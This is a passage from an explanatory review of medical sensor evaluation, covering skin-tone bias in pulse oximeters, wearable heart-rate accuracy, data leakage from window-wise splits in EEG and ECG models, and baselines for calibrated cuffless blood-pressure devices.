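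The effect is larger when oxygen is low, because there is more oxygen-poor hemoglobin in the blood. Pologe and colleagues showed this without using skin. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and placed a glass slide in the light path, coated with nail polish that absorbs more at shorter wavelengths, as melanin does. The polish shifted the center of the red LED's spectrum by about 7 nanometers. The LED oximeter read too high, and the error grew at lower saturations, while the laser oximeter's readings didn't change.

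Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, used Hampshire pigs, which have dark and light patches of skin on the same body. They attached a sensor to each kind of patch, lowered the animal's saturation from 100 to about 70 percent, and took around ten arterial samples as it fell. R rose less under pigmented skin, where the red signal had lost sensitivity and the infrared signal was almost unaffected. Differences in illness, age or treatment can't explain this result, because both sensors measured the same blood at the same moment.

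The pig experiment used two animals and six usable pairs of recordings, and repeated recordings from one animal aren't independent. The LEDs were equally bright on both kinds of skin, so the signal from the dark patches was weaker. The sensors also measured reflected light, unlike a finger clip. The experiment supports the claim that pigment flattens the response, but the size of the effect in pigs is weak evidence of how large the error is in a person wearing a commercial device.

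Researchers still disagree on whether the LED's broad spectrum fully explains the effect of skin pigment. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, simulated photon paths through six layers of skin at 43 melanin levels and 11 saturation levels. Their pulse simulations used only two exact wavelengths, 655 and 940 nanometers, so melanin couldn't shift the spectrum, yet R still fell as melanin increased. The result may not carry over to a fingertip, because their skin model includes extra scattering in darker skin and places the light source and detector a fraction of a millimeter apart. Still, it gives reason to doubt that replacing the LED with a laser would remove the entire effect. Chan and colleagues add a melanin term to the calibration formula, which greatly reduced the error in the simulation. To use this correction, a device would have to measure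 the wearer's pigment.

### Tests on volunteers and patients

Pologe and colleagues also tested their laser on 18 healthy volunteers, nine with very dark and nine with very light skin. Each wore two commercial LED oximeters and four laser prototypes at once while breathing less and less oxygen. One LED device read 3.25 points too high on average in the dark-skinned group and 1.03 points too high in the light-skinned group. The other read 3.07 and 2.27 points too high. The laser's average error was 0.26 points in the dark-skinned group and −0.01 points in the light-skinned group.

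This design covers low saturations that doctors could not ethically leave untreated in patients, and every device measured each person. It can't show much about how well the laser would work on sick patients. The analysis left out readings with a weak pulse signal, which are common in cold or very ill people. Nine people per group is also a small sample, even with many readings from each. Four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototypes.

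*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests on patients. It tested five fingertip models that NHS England had supplied to people with covid-19 for use at home. The participants were 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive-care units, and the researchers deliberately included many people with darker skin. Just before a routine arterial blood sample, staff put two of the oximeters on fingers of the same hand, which gave 11,018 pairs of readings. The researchers measured skin color with a handheld instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

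At the same true saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with the median dark skin tone than for one with the median light tone, depending on the device. All five devices read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. The higher readings for darker skin therefore increased the error at low saturations but could reduce it at high ones.

The home scheme told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94 percent or below. Martin and colleagues counted how often the reading was above 94 when the true saturation was 92 or lower. This happened in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin, depending on the oximeter model. The rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin. False alarms were less common in people with darker skin.

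The devices were made for home use, but the participants were critically ill. Such patients often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which may enlarge the skin-tone effect, so the rates could be different at home. Only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples had a saturation below 88 percent, so the results for severe oxygen shortage are imprecise. The study covers five cheap models, not hospital monitors.

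Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three other devices on 100 patients in Brazil and found no evidence of a skin-tone effect, but their intervals are too wide to contradict Martin and colleagues. For two of the devices, readings were an estimated 2 points or so higher in patients with dark skin on the back of the hand than in those with light skin. The 95 percent interval for one of them ran from 5 points higher to 0.9 points lower. The third device showed almost no gap. Readings did rise with age relative to the true value, by 0.05 to 0.06 points per year. Over 30 years that adds up to more than 1.5 points, as much as the largest skin-tone difference in the English study.

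Hospital records drew wide attention to the problem in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent, the true saturation was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. Doctors need these rates because they see the oximeter reading and not the true saturation. The measurements came from ordinary care, so they reflect the monitors and patients that hospitals have.

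The records are weaker evidence about the device itself. Race is a rough stand-in for skin color, saturation can change within ten minutes, and staff draw arterial blood mainly from patients they are worried about. The rate of misleading readings also depends on how common low oxygen is in each group, as the share of wrong alarms did in Baygin and colleagues' example. Suppose an oximeter shows 92 to 96 for 1 in 10 people whose true value is below 88 and for 6 in 10 of everyone else, whatever their skin color. If 10 of 100 people in a group are truly below 88, 1.8 percent of these readings are misleading. If 30 of 100 are, the figure is 6.7 percent. Martin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing readings at the same true saturation. The records show the consequences in practice, and the prospective measurements show that the device contributes to them.

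### A small bias near an alarm threshold

A difference of 1.5 points can matter when a patient's saturation is close to the alarm threshold. Suppose the true saturation is 88 percent, the alarm sounds below 90, and the device's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. With no bias, the alarm stays silent only if the reading is at least 2 points too high, which happens about 16 percent of the time. If the device reads 1.5 points too high on average, a further error of 0.5 points is enough, and the alarm stays silent about 40 percent of the time.

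For a patient whose true value is 92, the same bias lowers the false-alarm rate from 16 to 4 percent, consistent with the fewer false alarms that Martin and colleagues saw in darker skin. Raising the threshold to 91.5 for everyone would bring the biased patient's miss rate back to 16 percent, but it would raise the false-alarm rate for an unbiased patient at 92 from 16 to 40 percent. With a less noisy device, the bias would still raise the miss rate. At a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, the miss rate for a true value of 88 would be 2 percent without the bias and 31 percent with it.

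Root-mean-square error, the accuracy measure that manufacturers usually report, barely reflects any of this. In the example it rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 points, still within the 3-point limit that regulators commonly apply. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in this error across skin tones, although the miss rates differed severalfold.

Benner and colleagues used the same bell-curve reasoning to estimate what better light sources could achieve. They started with pooled results from hospital studies, in which the mean error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. For a reading of 94 percent, this gives a 14 percent chance that a Black patient's true saturation is below 88 percent, and a 7 percent chance for a White patient. Averaged over the readings hospitals typically record, the chances are 5.4 and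 2.6 percent.

They then drew a straight line through the two groups' errors against published melanin levels and extended it to zero melanin, to represent a device with single-wavelength light. The predicted risk fell to 0.9 percent in both groups, a reduction of 83 percent for Black patients and 65 percent for White patients. A straight line always fits two points, and the calculation attributes the whole difference between the groups to melanin, though the patients may also have differed in illness and blood flow. It also uses one average error at all saturations, while Martin and colleagues saw the error change sign. A lower risk is plausible and agrees with the laser pilot, but the percentages are guesses until someone tests such a device on patients.

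### Models that take the reading as input

Many intensive-care models take the oximeter reading as an hourly input. If nothing else in the chart reveals the bias, a patient whose reading of 92 percent corresponds to a true saturation of 90.5 gets the same risk estimate as one whose true saturation is 92. Scoring systems with fixed steps have the same problem. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, adds two points for a reading of 92 or 93 percent and only one for 94 or 95.

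The bias can also enter the labels. Suppose a model predicts which patients will need extra oxygen, and its training labels record who received it. Nurses decide that partly by looking at the same oximeter, so a patient with falsely high readings gets oxygen later or not at all, and is then labeled as not needing it. The model learns to reproduce the oximeter's error, and it scores well because the test labels contain the same error. Scoring a smartwatch's oxygen estimates against a finger oximeter has a similar problem, and a developer needs arterial blood measurements to tell whether both devices are wrong.

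Recording skin tone would help, but a single correction wouldn't work for all devices, because the size of the error and the saturation at which it changes sign vary by model, and hospital charts often don't name the oximeter. Race is a poor substitute for a color measurement because skin tones overlap between self-identified racial groups. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to give more weight to trends than to single readings. A model could likewise use changes from a person's earlier values, which would cancel a constant offset but not a flattened response. In the pigs, the signal under dark skin changed less for the same loss of oxygen, so a dangerous fall would look smaller than it was.

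### Proposed US rules for testing oximeters

The current international standard requires readings from only ten people, according to Martin and colleagues. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft dated January 7, 2025, recommends a much larger test, with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of readings at oxygen saturations from 70 to 100 percent. Staff would sort the volunteers into three groups using a ten-step color chart, the Monk Skin Tone scale, and each group would make up at least a quarter of the total. At least half of the darkest group would also need to have very dark skin as measured by an instrument.

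A device's overall root-mean-square error would have to stay below 3 percentage points. Its average error, or bias, would also have to differ by less than 3.5 points between any two skin-tone groups at saturations of 70 to 85 percent, and by less than 1.5 points above 85 percent. A second check would apply the same bias limits across a 100-degree range of measured skin color.

These limits would catch the worst devices. However, the 1.5-point limit is at the top of the range that Martin and colleagues measured, where missed cases were already much more frequent in dark skin. They suggest that regulators consider a stricter limit. In the earlier example, a bias just under the limit would raise the miss rate from 16 to nearly 40 percent. Healthy volunteers with good circulation are also an easier test than patients.

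The proposal was still a draft in the fall of 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as under construction. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the fiscal 2027 list, published on October 1, 2026, makes the final version a second-tier priority. Until the agency finishes it, the 2013 guidance remains in place. The final version would be a recommendation, not a binding rule. Undark (2025) reported that the draft also leaves out products sold for general wellness, sports or aviation, although people buy many of these in stores and online.

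### Optical heart rate in the laboratory

A heart-rate sensor needs only the timing of the pulses. Most watches use green light for this, which melanin absorbs more strongly than red light. Melanin can make each pulse in the signal smaller, but it doesn't change the pulse rate, so there is no reason to expect the steady offset that oximeters have. Errors are more likely when the signal is already weak and the device mistakes noise or arm movement for the heartbeat.

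Bent and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, tested six wrist devices against an ECG on 53 people spread across the six categories of the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale. The participants sat still, breathed deeply at a set pace, walked and typed. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, but accuracy differed between devices and between activities. The average error was 30 percent higher during activity than at rest.

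This was a careful test of the consumer watches of its day, but it does not rule out a skin-tone effect. It had only about nine people per skin type, and the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to the sun rather than its color. Walking and typing are milder than running or stair climbing, where a weak signal would matter more. Manufacturers have since replaced both the sensors and the software, so the ranking of devices is mostly of historical interest.

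Later evidence is mixed. *Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement with Wrist-Worn Wearable Devices in Various Skin Tones* (Koerber et al., 2022) reviewed ten studies with 469 participants. Four reported significantly less accurate heart rates in people with darker skin. In another, accuracy was similar but the devices recorded fewer data points for people with darker skin. Missing data are easy to overlook because discarded windows don't count toward the average error. A model that uses the watch's output also gets more gaps for some people than for others.

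The FDA draft also covers the pulse rate that oximeters display. It recommends motion tests for every device that monitors continuously, and tests with a very weak pulse for devices labeled for that condition. An electronic simulator can supply the weak signal, for example one in which the pulse changes the light by only 0.3 percent. For the motion tests, the manufacturer chooses the movements and describes their type, size and frequency. A motion test is easy to repeat, but its result may not hold for other movements. A device that works during hand waving at one speed may fail when the wearer's steps match the heart's rhythm, as can happen on a mountain walk like the one Meier and colleagues recorded.

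### Pressure, position and cold

The tightness of a sensor's strap also changes the signal. Tightening a loose strap improves contact and strengthens the pulse signal, until the strap squeezes the small vessels shut and the signal weakens. Pressure also changes the shape of the pulse wave, which matters more for models that estimate blood pressure from that shape than for heart rate. Researchers can separate these effects in a laboratory by applying several known pressures to the same person while taking reference readings with an ECG and a cuff. In daily use nobody records the pressure, so a model can't easily distinguish a tighter strap from a change in the arteries. Some researchers try to correct for a moved sensor in software without new reference measurements, but this can't recover the pulse if the sensor didn't detect it.

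Moving the sensor clip by a few millimeters on the same fingertip can change the amount of melanin in the light's path. Pologe and colleagues note that in many people with dark skin, the finger is much darker behind the base of the nail than beneath the nail. Finger size, nail length and clip design determine which part the light passes through. Barros and colleagues measured skin color on the back of the hand and on the underside of the fingertip and found only a weak correlation (0.23). A study that measures color at one place and oxygen at another will therefore obscure the relationship between them.

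Cold reduces blood flow in the skin, which may also add to the effect of pigment on oximeter readings. Pologe and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on 146 healthy volunteers in which readings were too high in darker skin, and low blood flow appeared to make the error worse. A test would miss this combination if it varied skin tone only in people with warm hands, or if it tested cold hands almost only in people with light skin.

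## The same recordings divided by window or by patient

Without taking new measurements, researchers can keep the recordings and the model the same and change only whether they divide the data into training and test sets by window or by patient. If the model scores much higher when the data are split by window, it has benefited from seeing the test patients during training. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) calls this contamination window leakage and measures its effect on two public EEG datasets.

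### Two EEG datasets, each split in two ways

One dataset covers 121 children aged 7 to 12, who counted cartoon characters during the recording. Of these, 61 had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The other covers 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. The adults sat still with their eyes open for two minutes. Aggul kept the same 18 electrodes from both datasets and cut the recordings into 2-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. This gave 15,014 windows from the children and 17,056 from the adults.

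The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It received 252 numbers per window, mostly signal strength in several frequency bands at each electrode. For the window-wise test, Aggul trained the model on a random 80 percent of the windows and tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. For the subject-wise test, Aggul divided the people into eight groups and tested the model on each group in turn, after training it only on people from the other groups.

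| Dataset | Score | Window-wise split | Subject-wise split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| ADHD | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.663 |
| Parkinson's | Balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Parkinson's | AUROC | 0.994 | 0.675 |

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. When tested on new people, the model kept about a quarter of its advantage over guessing for ADHD and about a seventh for Parkinson's. Its plain accuracy for Parkinson's was 68 percent, but labeling every adult a patient would have been right 67 percent of the time.

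The window-wise split helped the model because the training and test sets shared both children and samples. Each child had about 124 windows, so practically every child appeared in both sets. The windows also overlapped, so a test window shared no samples with the training data only if both its neighbors were also in the test set, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. About 96 percent of the test windows had half or all of their samples in the training data.

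### Recognizing the person and recalling the label

A person's diagnosis is the same in all of their windows, so a model can score well without learning any sign of disease. It can learn what Anna's EEG looks like, match a new window to it, and repeat the label from her other windows. Her anatomy, the electrode contact and the noise in that day's session could all identify her. These cues don't help the model diagnose a patient it has never seen.

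Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, tested this explanation by replacing diagnoses with random labels. They used EEG from 88 people who had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither, and gave each person one of these three labels at random for all of their windows. A model could then predict the label only by recognizing whose signal it was. With a window-wise split, their model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 at best, was 97.6 with the true labels and 97.1 with the random ones. With the true labels and a subject-wise split, it was 48.7. When they trained the same model to identify the person instead, it scored 98.7.

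Including more people in the dataset weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues used PTB-XL, an ECG collection, with data from 17,596 people and five diagnostic classes. The window-wise score was 88.0 with true labels and 71.2 with random ones, while the subject-wise score was 60.0. The model had therefore learned something about heart disease, but the window-wise score with random labels was still higher than the subject-wise score. The windows were one second long and most people had only one ten-second recording, so the model may have recognized the recording from its noise and electrode positions, rather than the heart.

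*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separates the effect of overlap between windows from the effect of training on the same person. It used 306 recordings from 165 people with and without Parkinson's disease, who walked with force sensors under their feet. The models forecast the force a fraction of a second ahead. In the table, an error of 1 is roughly what a model would get by always predicting the average.

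| Test windows | Recurrent network | Transformer | Simple feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 0.123 | 0.144 | 0.146 |
| Separate stretches of the same recordings, no shared samples | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.157 |
| New people | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

Samples shared between training and test windows explain a quarter to a half of the gap in error between random windows and new people, depending on the model. The rest of the gap remains even when the training and test windows are well apart in time. Of the three models, the recurrent network had the lowest error on random windows but the highest on new people, so the way the recordings are split can change which model a developer chooses.

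Subramanian then took the 54 people with more than one recording and kept the whole test recording out of training. Adding a different recording of the same person to the training data cut the recurrent network's error from 0.218 to 0.156. Familiarity with a person's gait clearly helped, but it is less clear that the models stored anyone's identity. Subramanian checked whether windows from the same person were closest to each other inside the model, and found no significant effect after counting each person only once.

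The gap is smaller here than in the EEG diagnoses because the correct label changes from moment to moment, so a model can't memorize one label per patient. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) earlier found the same contrast in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*. Their network distinguished 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8 percent when the data were split by window and 53.0 percent when they were split by subject. For seizures, which start and stop within one person's recording, accuracy fell only from 79.1 to 65.1 percent.

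In some data, shuffling the windows before dividing them hardly inflates the results. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for recordings that use near-infrared light to follow blood oxygen in the brain, compared shuffled windows with separate blocks of time from the same people. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower on average with the separate blocks, and only 0.3 points lower when two of the tasks were left out. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in another dataset of this kind, where neighboring windows shared 80 percent of their samples. Their transformer's F1 score fell from 83.7 with shuffled windows to 59.0 on later windows from the same people and 55.0 on new people, so most of the inflation came from shuffling overlapping windows.

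### How many published scores are affected

Brookshire and colleagues also examined 63 papers, all published since 2018, that used deep learning on EEG to detect a psychiatric or neurological condition. Only 17 (27 percent) clearly divided the recordings by patient, so that no one appeared in both the training and test sets. Another 39 divided them by window, three did both, and four described the split too vaguely to tell. The search was not exhaustive, and the 39 include studies that trained a separate model for each patient. That can be a fair design for a seizure detector that will serve only that patient, but not for diagnosis, because a patient whose label is available for training has already been diagnosed.

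The schizophrenia literature has the same problem. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, reviewed 119 evaluations from 95 papers. They found leakage in 74 evaluations, none in 25, and too little description to judge in 20. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97 percent with leakage and 86 percent without it. That comparison mixes datasets and models, so they also ran tests on three public datasets, changing only the split.

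| Dataset | Boosted decision trees, window-wise → subject-wise | Pretrained EEG model, window-wise → subject-wise |
|---|---|---|
| 84 adolescents, Moscow | 95.4% → 82.3% | 96.4% → 83.5% |
| 28 adults, Warsaw | 97.5% → 64.7% | 98.3% → 73.1% |
| 77 adults, Budapest | 94.4% → 64.9% | 88.8% → 59.4% |

The pretrained model had learned from a very large collection of other people's EEG, but it was about as vulnerable to window-wise splitting as the decision trees. Both models scored highest on the Warsaw data with a window-wise split, but highest on the Moscow data when tested on new people. The Warsaw dataset has only 28 people, and 43 of the 95 papers used it.

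The effect also appears in movement data. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, used 623 recorded hops to predict which of 72 people feared another injury after knee-ligament surgery. One model's accuracy was 0.91 when they divided the hops at random between training and testing, and 0.66 when they tested on people left out of training.

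### Leakage after a subject-wise split

Splitting by patient doesn't stop every leak. Developers often compute hundreds of features and keep those that best separate patients from healthy people. If they rank the features on the whole dataset before splitting it, data from the test people influence the choice of the model's inputs. Racz and Csukly gave each person a single set of averaged features, so that no one could appear in both the training and test sets, and compared ranking before the split with ranking on the training people alone. Ranking before the split raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average. Karbalaie and colleagues fixed ten features with a single ranking before any of their tests. This keeps their comparison of splits fair, but if the ranking included people who later served as test cases, even the 0.66 is too high.

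Test data can also leak into training through the decision of when to stop. A neural network usually trains until its score on a separate validation group stops improving. If the same people are then used for the final test, training has stopped at the point that suits them best. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models to compare ways of splitting the data. When they held out each person in turn for both stopping and testing, a fairly large network reached a median balanced accuracy of 100 percent for Parkinson's disease. When they used one person for stopping and another for testing, accuracy fell for more than 90 percent of the people in the two disease tasks, and the smallest network did best. The flawed test had favored bigger models because they can fit the validation person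 more closely.

### Counting people instead of windows

Aggul also trained four neural networks with a subject-wise split and averaged the predictions for each person's windows into one prediction. The best network for ADHD had a balanced accuracy of 73.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 65.6 to 80.4. The best for Parkinson's had 63.5 percent, with an interval from 55.3 to 71.6. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because each is the best of four results on the same people.

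Aggul obtained these intervals by repeatedly drawing people, not windows, at random. If the 15,014 windows from the children were independent, the interval for ADHD would extend about 0.7 points on either side instead of 7 or 8. Cutting the recordings into 1-second windows increases the number of windows to 31,716, but there are still 121 children. None of the differences Aggul tested between networks was statistically significant, although the largest was about 8 points.

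Counting windows can therefore make a chance difference look like progress. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated pairs of equally accurate models and checked how often a statistical test declared one of them better, which should happen 5 percent of the time. When the claim was about new people and every window counted as an independent observation, it happened 72.4 percent of the time. Correcting for the similarity of neighboring windows lowered the rate only to 66.2 percent, because the simulated people still differed from one another. When the test used a single difference between the models for each person, the rate was 5.5 percent.

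These simulations assumed that no test person appeared in training. A subject-wise split makes the score fairer, but the test windows still aren't independent. Shi and colleagues also tested overlapping windows on real recordings of people's movements. With a 75 percent overlap, the number of test windows rose almost fourfold, but the information in them, measured by how much the uncertainty shrank, rose by a factor of only 1.75 to 1.94.

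### What recognizing the person is worth for blood pressure

Blood pressure varies within a person, unlike a diagnosis, but it usually varies more between people. Suppose people's average systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and each person's pressure varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. The total variance is 15² + 5² = 250.

A model that can recognize people but can't measure pressure would learn each person's average from their training windows and repeat it. With a window-wise split, its only error would be the variation within each person, about 5 mmHg root-mean-square. It would also explain 225 of the 250 units of variance, or 90 percent, and a plot of its estimates against the true values would look impressive. For a new person, it would have no learned average, and its best estimate would be the population average, which gives an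 error of √250, or about 15.8 mmHg.

The model is the same in both tests. An error of 5 is therefore evidence that a model reads pressure from the pulse wave only if the people in the test set were not in its training data, or if the researchers show that its estimates follow the rises and falls in each person's pressure. For this reason, the blood-pressure collection PulseDB has one test set of people who also appear in the training data and another of new people.

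### A fair test for a device calibrated to its owner

Developers of blood-pressure watches can reasonably reply that their devices aren't meant to work on new users without calibration. Cohen and Brady (2025), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary for the American Heart Association, write that most cuffless devices need regular calibration with a cuff, and that the output often represents a change since calibration. *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring* reports that users of Samsung's app take two or three cuff readings in a row every 28 days. If every user supplies reference readings, testing a model on people whose data was also used to train it matches the way they will use the device. Del Pup and colleagues likewise accept training and testing on the same people for brain-computer interfaces.

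The reply is right about the people, but a window-wise split still gives the model far more reference values than a user would. There may be hundreds per person, some from seconds before or after the test window. A realistic test supplies only the calibration readings. It also needs a baseline that uses those readings alone, because they are already a good estimate without any sensor.

Suppose a person takes one cuff reading and the device simply repeats it forever. The reading differs from the person's average by a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, and so does the true pressure at a later moment. The difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 mmHg. More readings make the baseline better, provided that they come from separate occasions:

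| Reference readings, no sensor | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| None, population average | 15.8 mmHg |
| One cuff reading | 7.1 mmHg |
| Average of three separate readings | 5.8 mmHg |
| Average of very many readings | 5.0 mmHg |

Three readings in a row help less than the table suggests, because they are all taken while the person is in the same state. A calibrated device's error has to be below about 7.1 mmHg before its sensor has contributed anything. The usual standard for automatic arm cuffs allows a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg, so in this example a watch that only repeated one old cuff reading would meet that limit.

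The baseline's error also depends on how long after calibration the test takes place. Suppose that, of the 25 units of variance within a person, 16 come from differences between days and 9 from changes within a day. Reusing the calibration cuff reading as the estimate would then give an error of √(9 + 9), or 4.2 mmHg, later the same day, and 7.1 mmHg on another day. A device with an error of 5 mmHg would be worse than this baseline on the day of calibration but better a week later. Tests of calibrated devices should therefore cover later days, and the baseline should start from the same cuff readings as the device.

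Existing tests only partly meet these conditions. In *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit*, researchers tested a chest belt with ECG and PPG sensors. They trained personal models on the first half of each patient's recording and tested them on the second, so no training data came from after the test period. But they also reset the device to the average reference pressure over the first three minutes of each test period, so the baseline to beat is that average carried forward. *Take it Personally* (2026), which estimates emotions from pulse recordings in daily life, divides each person's data by whole days, so training and test windows never come from the same day.

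The sensor in a calibrated device has not always improved on the calibration alone. MDedge's *cuffless blood pressure monitors still numbers game* reports that Microsoft Research's Aurora Project, a large study of devices based on the shape and arrival time of the pulse wave, found that their readings added nothing to the baseline model. An FDA spokesman told MDedge that the agency's testing differs from Aurora's, and that the maker of a cuff-calibrated device must state how long its readings stay accurate and test it over that period. The FDA has since issued a draft on clinical testing, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026).

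A long test can still be too easy if nobody's blood pressure changes much. If a new drug lowers a person's average by 10 mmHg after calibration, repeating the old cuff reading gives an error of √(50 + 100), or 12.2 mmHg, so a sensor that tracks the drop has a clear advantage. To measure this, researchers can train the general model on other people, calibrate it to each test person with the few cuff readings a buyer would take, and score it on later days that include changes in treatment, sleep and exercise. They should then calculate the improvement over repeating the cuff reading separately for each person.

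## Blood pressure and heart rhythm models tested on other datasets

Tests on external datasets change the place and the equipment as well as the people. Researchers have run many such tests on models that estimate blood pressure from a pulse wave without a cuff and models that detect atrial fibrillation in an ECG. The blood pressure models mostly lost their small advantage over always guessing the same value, while the atrial fibrillation models kept most of their accuracy.

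### PulseDB and its three test sets

Most cuffless models start from hospital data, because an arterial line gives a continuous reference pressure and few healthy people would accept one. *PulseDB* (Wang, Mohseni and colleagues, 2023) contains 5.2 million ten-second windows of ECG, PPG and arterial-line pressure from 5,361 patients. Of these, 2,423 were in intensive care in Boston (data from the public MIMIC-III collection) and 2,938 had surgery in Seoul (data from VitalDB). Both hospitals recorded PPG at the fingertip.

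Before PulseDB, research groups built their own datasets from the public records, so their results were hard to compare. Wang and colleagues list 17 such studies, in which the reported errors tended to grow with the number of patients. A study of 39 people reported a systolic MAE of 0.93 mmHg, and one of 1,131 people reported 12.08 mmHg. All the studies that tested on both new people and people from the training data found larger errors on the new people.

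PulseDB keeps a window only if the pulse wave and the arterial pressure wave have a correlation of at least 0.9. This removes disturbed recordings, but a watch can't apply the same filter because it has no arterial line. Scores on PulseDB are therefore measured on unusually clean windows.

The known-patient test set contains 40 windows from each of 2,506 people, chosen at random from the same recordings as that person's 360 training windows. The new-patient set contains 400 windows from each of 279 other people. The extreme-pressure set contains 1,340 windows from another 242 people, selected to meet an Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation device standard, which requires at least 5 percent of systolic readings to be 100 mmHg or lower, at least 5 percent to be 160 or higher, and at least 20 percent to be 140 or higher.

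Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained five networks on PulseDB using only the PPG signal. The table shows the systolic mean absolute error (MAE) in mmHg for two of these networks, trained separately for each test.

| Test set | Constant baseline | Small network (LeNet) | Large network (XResNet) |
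|---|---|---|---|
| Known patients | 16.7 | 14.7 | 9.4 |
| New patients | 16.5 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| New patients, extreme pressures | 25.5 | 18.6 | 19.4 |

The large network's error was 43 percent lower than the constant baseline's on known patients but only 15 percent lower on new ones. For diastolic pressure, its error on new patients was 8.5 mmHg, compared with 9.8 mmHg for the baseline. Moulaeifard and colleagues point out that any MAE above 7 mmHg receives the lowest grade under an industry standard for cuffless devices.

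The small network did as well as the large one on new patients, so the large network's 5 mmHg lead on known patients probably came from recognizing them. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they followed one network through 100 passes over the training data. At first it predicted the average pressure for everyone. Its error on known patients then fell until the last pass, but its error on new patients started to rise within 20 passes.

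On the extreme-pressure set, most networks underestimated systolic pressure by more than 10 mmHg on average, and the constant baseline had a similar bias. When the pulse wave carries little information about pressure, a network's best estimate is near the training average, which is too low for a group selected to include many people with high pressure.

### Four datasets from elsewhere

Moulaeifard and colleagues then tested the large network on four datasets that other groups had prepared. Sensors covers 1,195 intensive-care patients. UCI also comes from intensive care but has no patient identifiers, and studies have counted from 942 to 12,000 people in it. PPGBP consists of 2.1-second recordings from 218 people with cardiovascular conditions, and BCG covers 40 mostly healthy people with an average age of 34.

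The researchers trained on PulseDB's surgery patients, its intensive-care patients or both, and chose the training windows in three ways each time. Most cells below therefore give a range of systolic MAE in mmHg. The locally trained figure is the result of the better of two networks from an earlier benchmark. The constant is an estimate of the error from always predicting the dataset's own average. That error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation if pressures follow a bell curve.

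| Test data | Constant | Trained locally | Trained on surgery | Trained on intensive care | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 17.4 | 17.3 | 16.3–19.6 | 32.9–40.9 | 19.3–28.7 |
| UCI | not estimated | 16.6 | 19.7–25.1 | 40.6–44.9 | 21.2–32.5 |
| PPGBP | 16.4 | 11.0 | 18.7–26.8 | 33.3–35.7 | 18.8–27.4 |
| BCG | 12.2 | 9.9 | 10.1–18.2 | 17.1–27.0 | 13.4–16.9 |

UCI has no estimate because its published standard deviation, 11.2 mmHg, is about half the value another study reported for the same collection. The lowest number in each range is slightly optimistic because a developer wouldn't know in advance which way of choosing windows would work best.

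Even so, the transferred models beat the constant baseline only on Sensors and BCG, and on Sensors by about 1 mmHg. Moulaeifard and colleagues note that some transferred models match models trained on the dataset itself. This is true for Sensors, but the local models there hardly beat the constant either. On PPGBP, the local model's error was 11.0 mmHg and the best transferred model's was 18.7 mmHg, so the signals contained information that the transferred model couldn't use.

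Training on surgery patients alone gave the lowest systolic error on all four datasets, although the difference on PPGBP was less than 0.1 mmHg. The combined training set was about twice as large as either part and more varied, but adding the intensive-care patients seems to have increased the error. Models trained only on intensive-care patients had errors above 30 mmHg on three of the four datasets.

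Transfer was also poor between PulseDB's two hospitals. On new surgery patients, a model trained on intensive-care patients had an error of 14.9 mmHg, the same as the constant baseline, while a locally trained model had an error of 12.7 mmHg. In the other direction, the errors were 20.3 mmHg for the transferred model, 17.7 mmHg for the constant baseline and 15.5 mmHg for the locally trained model.

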